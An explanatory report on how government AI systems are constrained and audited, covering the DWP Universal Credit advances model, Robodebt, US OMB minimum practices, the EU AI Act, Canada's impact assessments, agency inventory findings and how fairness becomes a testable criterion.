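# Built-in ethical constraints and audits of AI in government: what can and cannot be verified

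## What AI do government bodies use, and what is an audit of it?

Government bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to investigate, detain, pay or refuse. Often the software is a decision-support system, which scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while an official formally makes the decision. Built-in constraints and audits are two commonly proposed ways to keep such systems within ethical and legal limits. A built-in constraint is a limit on what a system may do that its makers place in its rules, training, filters or permissions, and not only in a policy document. An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by someone who gathers evidence and reports a finding. Both safeguards run into difficulty because some systems work in ways that nobody can interpret, and some agencies and suppliers do not want anyone to check them.

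US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or in a pilot. Common kinds include chatbots, summarisation and predictive modelling. US policy treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 such uses. This excludes 110 systems labelled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", so the count depends on how those systems were judged.

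### From fixed rules to agents

Government bodies use very different kinds of software under the name "AI". Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort it into five types according to what officials, citizens and auditors can do with each. The types run roughly from the easiest to read to the hardest.

Programmers write the rules in hand-coded systems such as Florida's ACCESS platform, which determines who is eligible for public benefits. Scholars disagree on whether such software counts as AI. When platforms like ACCESS go wrong, it is usually because someone coded a rule incorrectly. Anyone with the code can read each rule, but thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for one person to follow.

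Glass-box systems derive their rules from past cases, but experts can still inspect the result. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression. This is a formula that multiplies each fact about a family (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight (b₁, b₂ and so on), adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

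An auditor can read the weights. If b₇ is large and positive, the seventh fact raises the score, and the auditor can ask whether it should.

This kind of reading fails with black-box systems. A face recognition program typically runs on a deep neural network, which also consists of weights, but it has so many, in so many layers, that no single weight represents anything a person could name. Experts have to learn about the system from its behaviour. The difference between a glass box and a black box is one of degree, as Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge, since most readers can't interpret a regression with thousands of variables either.

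General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are black boxes that an outside company has usually trained for no particular task, on data that the agency never sees. New York City used one for its MyCity chatbot for business owners without testing it enough on local law, and the chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A language model can also explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not match how it produced the answer.

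Agents are general-purpose models with access to tools, so they can carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the state is upgrading it with a language model that can query government databases on a citizen's behalf. Someone has to monitor such a system as it acts and be able to stop it, because testing its outputs afterwards is not enough.

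### One application, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is a British welfare benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25, according to its *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025).

Before DWP pays a Universal Credit advance, a model gives the request a risk score, and requests above a threshold go to an official for review. The department's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model as a "supervised machine learning classifier", a program that learns from past cases with known answers how to sort new ones. The legal magazine Counsel explains that the model learns from the department's own data on fraudulent advance claims.

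Over three years, officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Neither figure covers honest claimants who waited longer because the model flagged them.

The claimant then receives a letter and may challenge the decision. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, examines how Universal Credit's online account communicates decisions in general, not advances in particular. It lists inadequate reasons and inaccurate statements of the claimant's appeal rights as problems. A person who gets no proper reason has little to argue against, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

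An auditor could examine each of these steps by checking the paperwork, behaviour, or effects on people.

| Step | Paperwork | Behaviour | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records of where the fraud labels came from | Recheck a sample of old cases | Which groups past investigators looked at most |
| Score | Test reports; the reason for the threshold | Send in pairs of requests that differ in one detail | Share of each group that the model flags |
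| Official | Guidance and training for reviewers | Give reviewers test cases with a wrong flag | Extra days of waiting; wrongful refusals |
| Letter | The template | Compare letters with case files | Whether recipients understand the reason |
| Appeal | Procedures and deadlines | Follow a sample of appeals through | Share of refusals that reviewers overturn |

Paperwork takes the least effort to check, but it is also the easiest to put in good order while the system does harm. Tests of behaviour catch undocumented faults, but only for inputs the tester thought of. The audit is ultimately about effects on people, but these take months to appear, and it can be hard to tell whether the model, the official or the letter caused them.

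### The parts of an audit

Public auditors have had common terms for auditing since long before AI. *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a standard from INTOSAI, the international body for national audit offices, defines an audit as a systematic process of obtaining and evaluating evidence to see whether conditions "conform to established criteria". An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the body responsible for what is being audited, and the people who will use the result, such as a parliament or the public.

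Suppose the criterion is that every refusal letter must give the reason for the refusal. For evidence, the auditor draws 200 letters at random and compares them with the case files. The finding is that 30 letters give no reason. The level of assurance determines what the auditor may then conclude about all the other letters. Reasonable assurance is high, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, as an opinion that the letters do, or do not, comply in all material respects. Limited assurance is weaker, and the auditor states only that the procedures performed turned up nothing to suggest that the letters do not comply. A reader in a hurry can easily mistake the weaker statement for the stronger one. Neither is a guarantee, since according to INTOSAI "audits can never provide absolute assurance".

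The criterion also determines the type of audit, and the same system could pass one type and fail another. In a compliance audit of the advances model, auditors would check whether refusals follow benefit law. In a performance audit, they would assess whether savings of under £5 million in three years justify the cost of running the model and the delays to claimants.

The criteria are the weak part of an AI audit. Compliance audits of algorithms have few agreed procedures or standards, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The paper proposes borrowing from financial auditing by using public criteria specific enough for an auditor to give an unambiguous answer on each. Such criteria also distinguish an audit from an impact assessment, which typically produces a list of risks rather than a pass or fail.

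The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, made an early official attempt to fill the gap in June 2021, when it published an accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For each of four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), the framework sets out key practices, with questions to ask and procedures for auditors. GAO developed these with experts from government, industry and nonprofits, partly because the inputs and operations of AI systems "are not always visible" to those who oversee them.

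### Who audits, and what they can see

Agencies often audit their own systems. In July 2025 DWP published its own assessment of the advances model and found "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It also announced that it would retrain the model, partly because this could reduce the statistical disparities it had measured. DWP knows its system better than any outsider does, but it decided what counted as minimal and had an interest in defending the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because agencies and companies, unlike DWP in this case, rarely share the results.

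An agency may instead hire a firm to do the audit, which gives the firm a financial reason to please the agency. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* accepts such audits only with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. One common proposal is to bar auditors from selling the client other services. The firm can test the system directly or verify tests that the agency has already run. Verifying existing tests is quicker for large jobs, but there is a greater risk that the firm will approve them without proper scrutiny.

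Inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside US agencies, and national audit offices or courts of audit have a legal mandate and are not paid by the programme they audit. Journalists and researchers need no mandate and can choose their own questions, but they often lack access to the system. The best-known example is a 2016 study by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against defendants of colour. Some specialists would not call the study an audit because ProPublica worked from outside, but it had a criterion, evidence and a published finding, and many commissioned audits give the public less than that.

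Sometimes journalists examine a system that the agency has also tested. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes Smart Check, a program Amsterdam piloted that gave welfare applicants a risk score based on municipal records of their addresses, family, income, assets and earlier claims. In testing, the city found that the model was biased and revised it. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

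What these auditors can find depends on their access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters (the weights set in training) and its internal activity as it handles an input. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place degrees of grey-box access between the two. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit.

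Black-box access means that auditors can't see a model's internals. Auditors would have this kind of access if Allegheny County withheld its model's weights, even though the model itself is readable. A black-box model is one that auditors can't interpret even when they have every parameter, such as a face recognition network.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results: deliberate secrecy by companies or the state, lack of technical expertise, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

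Each calls for a different remedy. A law or a court can end secrecy. DWP had used its advances model for some years before its top official gave MPs the first public figures on the model's impact, and there was no technical reason it couldn't have released them sooner. Training and hiring can fix a lack of expertise, as when a tribunal has a regression's weights but nobody present can interpret them. Neither disclosure nor training people makes a deep neural network readable.

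Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, adds that opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system. A claimant may not understand a system that the agency understands well, or the agency's analysts may not understand it either. In some cases, he argues, analysts cannot know what the system might do, however hard they try. When an agency says its AI is too complex to explain, the problem may therefore be only that it hasn't shared what it knows, which it could fix by disclosing its records.

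### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran on fixed rules that anyone with the specification could read, but it was unlawful. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. Using a method called income averaging, the system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

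In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and calculates a debt she does not owe. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University (ANU) later found in government data that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, ANU reported.

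The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

In 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. An auditor who checked only whether the software followed its specification would have passed it. Checking the software against the Act, or comparing a sample of debts with payslips, would have revealed the fault.

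The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that departments make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Disclosure without such a power might have changed little, since Whiteford warned about the averaging in 2017 and the department kept using it to raise debts until November 2019.

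## What must agencies check, and what have official auditors found?

An auditor could have checked Robodebt against the Social Security Act. But laws on benefits or policing rarely specify how well a model must work, so governments have begun to write duties specifically for AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, set out these duties in memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, which has the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies had 365 days to adopt a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

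### The US minimum practices

OMB lists seven practices, and all of them leave something to the agency's judgement.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce risks | Without the code, model or data, it may query the system, or send test data to the supplier and get results back |
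| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefit, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment; an official signs to accept the risk | It may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" in place of metrics |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system in use for adverse effects and unforeseen changes | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who interpret the output and act on it | It decides how often |
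| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe against significant harm | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment includes an independent review, but the reviewer works for the same agency and counts as independent as long as they did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can deploy the system despite any objections.

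OMB does not set a minimum level of performance that AI must reach in testing. Suppose an agency tests a fraud model and finds that half of the people the model flags did nothing wrong. The agency can record the result, sign to accept the risk and deploy the model, and it will have done both the testing and the assessment. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

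OMB's 2024 memorandum explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups. Its 2025 replacement does not repeat this requirement, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Agencies must still describe any data on legally protected groups and plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination, but they can do both without calculating an error rate for each group.

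GAO has found gaps in OMB's guidance as well as in how agencies apply it. In March 2026 GAO compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges identified by a panel of experts, and judged that the guidance did not fully address eight of them. An agency could therefore follow all of OMB's guidance and still miss a privacy risk that experts have identified. OMB gave no comments on the draft report.

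Each agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable.

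### Who decides that a system is high-impact?

The practices apply only once an agency decides that a system is high-impact, so deciding that it isn't is a simpler way to avoid them than a waiver. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including face recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of immigrants and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why the output is not "a principal basis" for a decision. Agencies rebutted it for the 110 systems that AI Analytics left out of its count of high-impact uses. The presumption is also partly circular, because OMB applies it to AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the same point an official must dispute to rebut it.

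The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and border control, has relied on this wording. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the department escapes the safeguards by pointing out that a person always reviews the output. OMB's text gives that defence limited support, because a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

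One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that scans the border, classifies what it detects, and alerts agents when it finds a likely person. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude argues that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. According to FedScoop, a federal technology news outlet, another disputed tool called ELITE uses generative AI to pull information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

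The argument for the tower seems stronger than the one for ELITE, because an officer can compare an ELITE address with the warrant it came from, but nobody can review a person the tower failed to report. DHS's classification of ELITE is reasonable if officers reject many of its addresses after checking them, but if they accept nearly all of them, the output looks like a principal basis, whatever the procedure is called. DHS could publish how many addresses officers reject.

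The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a similar dispute with its inspector general. In January 2026, the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). It did not list the pilot in its inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed in September. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Its deputy chief information officer wrote that the agency was "actively working" on its governance and risk management.

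### The EU's duties and their new dates

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the agency that uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, assessing evidence in criminal cases and examining asylum claims.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system in use. The agency must also keep the system's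 logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use in an EU database, although police, migration and border authorities register in a section closed to the public.

Before first using most Annex III systems, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Officials describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. They then notify the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The agency may start using the system without waiting for the regulator to reply or approve the assessment. In the US, by contrast, an agency can keep its assessment internal until OMB asks for it.

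For most Annex III uses outside biometrics, the provider assesses its own system against the Act and declares that it complies, without involving an outside body. An agency that relies on this declaration is therefore relying on the provider's own assessment.

The Act has an exemption similar to the American one. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Providers cannot claim the exemption for systems that profile people, so it would be harder to claim for a tool that scores individuals.

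Agencies do not yet have to meet any of these high-risk duties, because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their designs change significantly. A benefits model in use today could therefore run for more than three years before the agency has to comply.

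Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has officially published for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that the first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, appeared in October 2026. The others are still in development, so auditors lack agreed European criteria for questions such as how accurate a high-risk system must be.

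### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, issued the binding *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or produce assessments that inform them, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision.

Canada uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, rather than a yes-or-no test like OMB's. The answers produce an impact score, which places the system in one of four levels, divided at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the maximum score. The department must publish the result. It must also have experts review systems at Level II and above, and a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

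A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points there, the impact score falls by 15 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent would drop from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so optimistic answers about its safeguards can weaken the requirements it must meet. The answers are published, which offers some protection because outsiders can read and challenge them.

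In November 2025 the Canadian government also opened a public register of AI, which listed more than 400 systems. The register shows which systems exist, which is more basic information than the questionnaire collects. Auditors in the United States have spent much of their time on the question of which systems exist.

### The US deadline of 3 April 2026

Shortly after the US deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Responses ranged from full inventories to no reply, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

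The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported the most, filling in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help staff review colonoscopy and breast exam results. It moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. If those four really went out of service, the rule worked as intended. But the fields contain the department's own statements, and the public cannot tell from them how often a tool misses a tumour.

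Some agencies with few high-impact uses also had gaps in their safeguards. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols and independent review were incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of the requirements, and it listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

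Two agencies reclassified systems they had earlier called high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The EPA said it was "coordinating across internal offices" and would take any corrective action needed. The Department of Energy reclassified two of Microsoft's Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so it no longer had to apply the practices required for high-impact systems to them. The new classification may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, but the department did not respond to questions.

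Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool needed no waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Few agencies are likely to seek a waiver, which requires written reasons and a report to OMB, when they can reclassify a system instead.

The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

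DHS posted its update in July, and most of the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses now had entries. Some changes went the other way, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026):

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had previously entered.
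- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate reader a pilot, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress".
- ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- DHS retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used it since 2019.

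DHS gave reasons for some changes, explaining, for example, that a visa database it downgraded works as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact. It did not comment to reporters before publication. Its classification of the licence plate reader is harder to defend, because OMB exempts only pilots of limited scale and duration, and DHS did not explain how a tool in operation for months had become a pilot.

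### Missing records

Agencies themselves report what is in their inventories and whether they met their deadlines. Official auditors can also collect evidence, which may show that a document exists, that staff followed a process, or that the system behaves as required. Most US findings so far concern documents.

Some records are missing altogether. GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. In 2025, DHS's inspector general found that the department had left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025. More than half of these (65) were lawfully absent from the public list because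 they were research projects exempt from public reporting or uses too sensitive to publish. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a quality check on inventory entries, as Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reported.

An entry can also be wrong. GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses that DHS had listed as AI and found that one was not. DHS had no procedure for verifying that the uses it listed were AI.

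A complete AI inventory can still reveal little. GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether the systems gave accurate results. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, are much more critical, and argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. They differ from GAO partly because they want to know whether the public can judge a particular system's risks from its entry.

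The entry for Mobile Fortify supports their complaint. ICE agents use this app to photograph people and check their identity against government databases. The field on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights reads, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no rate of misidentification. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the face-matching models, which run on systems operated by CBP.

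### Checks that staff did not record

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported in September 2026 on how the agency checks the data behind its AI. IRS managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had checked data quality. The inspector general then looked for documentation in five cases, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). One case had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

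Five cases are too few to support a general rate. If they were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share without documents would run from about 28 to 99 per cent. The finding still matters for the four systems without documents, because an auditor who has only an interview cannot repeat the check, see which records it covered, or tell whether it turned up problems that someone decided to ignore. The missing documents do not show that the data were bad or that the models made mistakes.

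The unit responsible told the inspector general that it had not prioritized documentation, and acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it had already done so. OMB requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system. The IRS said that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete the assessments for the high-impact systems it had already deployed.

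In 2025, DHS's inspector general similarly found that the department had "limited evidence" to show why it considered its AI consistent with federal requirements, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department also had no formal process for reviewing and validating the data in its AI reports. Its systems may have complied, but neither the department nor the inspector general could show that they did.

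### How the systems perform

Fewer official findings concern what a system actually does. The tax inspector general has also reviewed the models the IRS uses to choose which tax returns to examine. A high percentage of the resulting examinations ended with no change to the tax owed, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. This is evidence about the models' performance, because a model that picks many correct returns wastes examiners' time and puts honest taxpayers through an examination. The inspector general suggested feeding the results of past examinations back into the models. But those results cover only returns the IRS examined, so they can't show how many incorrect returns the models missed.

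Wrong answers from a chatbot are easier to detect, since an auditor can ask questions with known answers. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reported that incorrect answers from the IRS's live chat and automated chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns, a problem that even complete paperwork would not have revealed.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further than most national audit offices in examining individual systems. In 2021 it published a framework with questions on governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied that framework to nine algorithms, some simple and some complex. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six failed one or more, and the risks included weak control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.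 Readers can see what passing meant because the criteria are public. Agencies will also find it harder to argue that the requirements are unrealistic, since three algorithms met them.

The nine audited algorithms are a small part of what the Dutch state uses. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the court surveyed 70 organisations and counted 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent of them were in the government's public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The court relied on the organisations' own answers, so the survey is a much weaker check on each system than the audit was. Examining all 433 as closely would take 49 audits of the same size.

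## Can a requirement such as fairness be turned into a test?

The Netherlands Court of Audit could say which of the nine algorithms it audited had passed because it had written down specific requirements beforehand. A requirement such as fairness takes more work to test because someone first has to decide which legal duty it refers to, what an auditor could measure to check that duty, and what result would count as a failure.

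### From principle to threshold

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gave risk scores to students who received a grant for living away from home, because some of them actually lived with their parents. The scoring had to respect the principle of equal treatment. EU law makes this principle more specific by prohibiting indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An agency can justify the disadvantage by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) made the duty measurable by comparing how often DUO classed students with and without a non-European migration background as high-risk. Students had such a background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

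Choosing a threshold is harder. In a Spanish pension case, the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination against part-time workers, more than 80 per cent of whom were women, but that figure sets no limit for other cases. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold because it depends on the number of people in the data as well as on the size of the gap. The gap between rates of 10.0 and 10.3 per cent is significant with 100,000 people in each group, while the gap between 10 and 18 per cent is not with 100 in each. Yet according to *Evaluation*, a chapter in a manual for audit software, a significant gap in false positive rates indicates that "the unprivileged group is being discriminated against". A court may also accept a large gap as justified.

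Other duties are harder still to turn into a number.

| Principle | Legal duty | What an auditor can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Do not disadvantage a protected group without justification | Share of each group that the system flags, or flags wrongly | How large a gap is too large, and whether the agency can justify it |
| Proportionality | Intrude on people no more than the aim requires | Cases found per check, compared with other methods | How much intrusion the aim is worth |
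| Lawful purpose | Use powers and data only as the law allows | Which data the system uses, and for what | Whether the law covers that use |
| Giving reasons | Tell people why the agency decided as it did | Share of letters that state a reason | Whether the reason is adequate and true |

DUO had figures that bear on proportionality. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, states that random checks found misuse of the grant among 3.6 per cent of students in 2014 and 3.8 per cent in 2017. When officials used the risk scores to choose whom to check, they found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases in 2014, about ten times the rate from random checks. A Dutch state commission on discrimination nonetheless concluded that DUO had not looked hard enough at alternatives. It advised the government to stop such profiling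 and check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. The commission gave weight to equal treatment, public trust and ease of explanation, which a higher hit rate does not automatically outweigh.

Amsterdam and its critics meant different things by "proportionality". The city planned to use Smart Check, a risk-scoring program it later abandoned, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The program's entry in a public list of government algorithms called it proportionate because staff would examine fewer applications unnecessarily (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*). The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment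 To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). An auditor could test the city's claim by counting unnecessary investigations. The council's objection would still apply if the model made no errors, because the city would still run every applicant through a fraud check.

Whether a system's purpose is lawful depends on what the statute permits. Austria's employment service designed AMAS, a system to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. The country's data protection authority banned it in 2020, arguing that the service had no legal basis for profiling people. A court sided with the service, and the authority appealed (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*). Showing that AMAS had equal error rates for men and women would not have settled the dispute, because the dispute was about the legal basis for profiling.

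### What Smart Check predicted

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare fraud algorithm, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a higher share of those it investigated. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and test results from the city and describes them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

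The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a glass-box model that adds up a separate contribution from each of its 15 inputs so that analysts can see what raised a score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

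Being able to read the model did not settle whether it predicted the right thing. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes several ways in which bias enters a system, three of which concern the target it predicts, the labels on its examples, and the choice of examples. All three were possible here. The target was broader than fraud, because an application could need investigating over a mistake in the paperwork. Staff supplied the labels, so the model could learn their prejudices. The examples covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate, a problem known as selective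 labels.

The same study describes a British medical school that trained a program on its earlier admissions decisions in the 1980s. The program rejected women and people with an immigrant background more often, as the school's staff had done.

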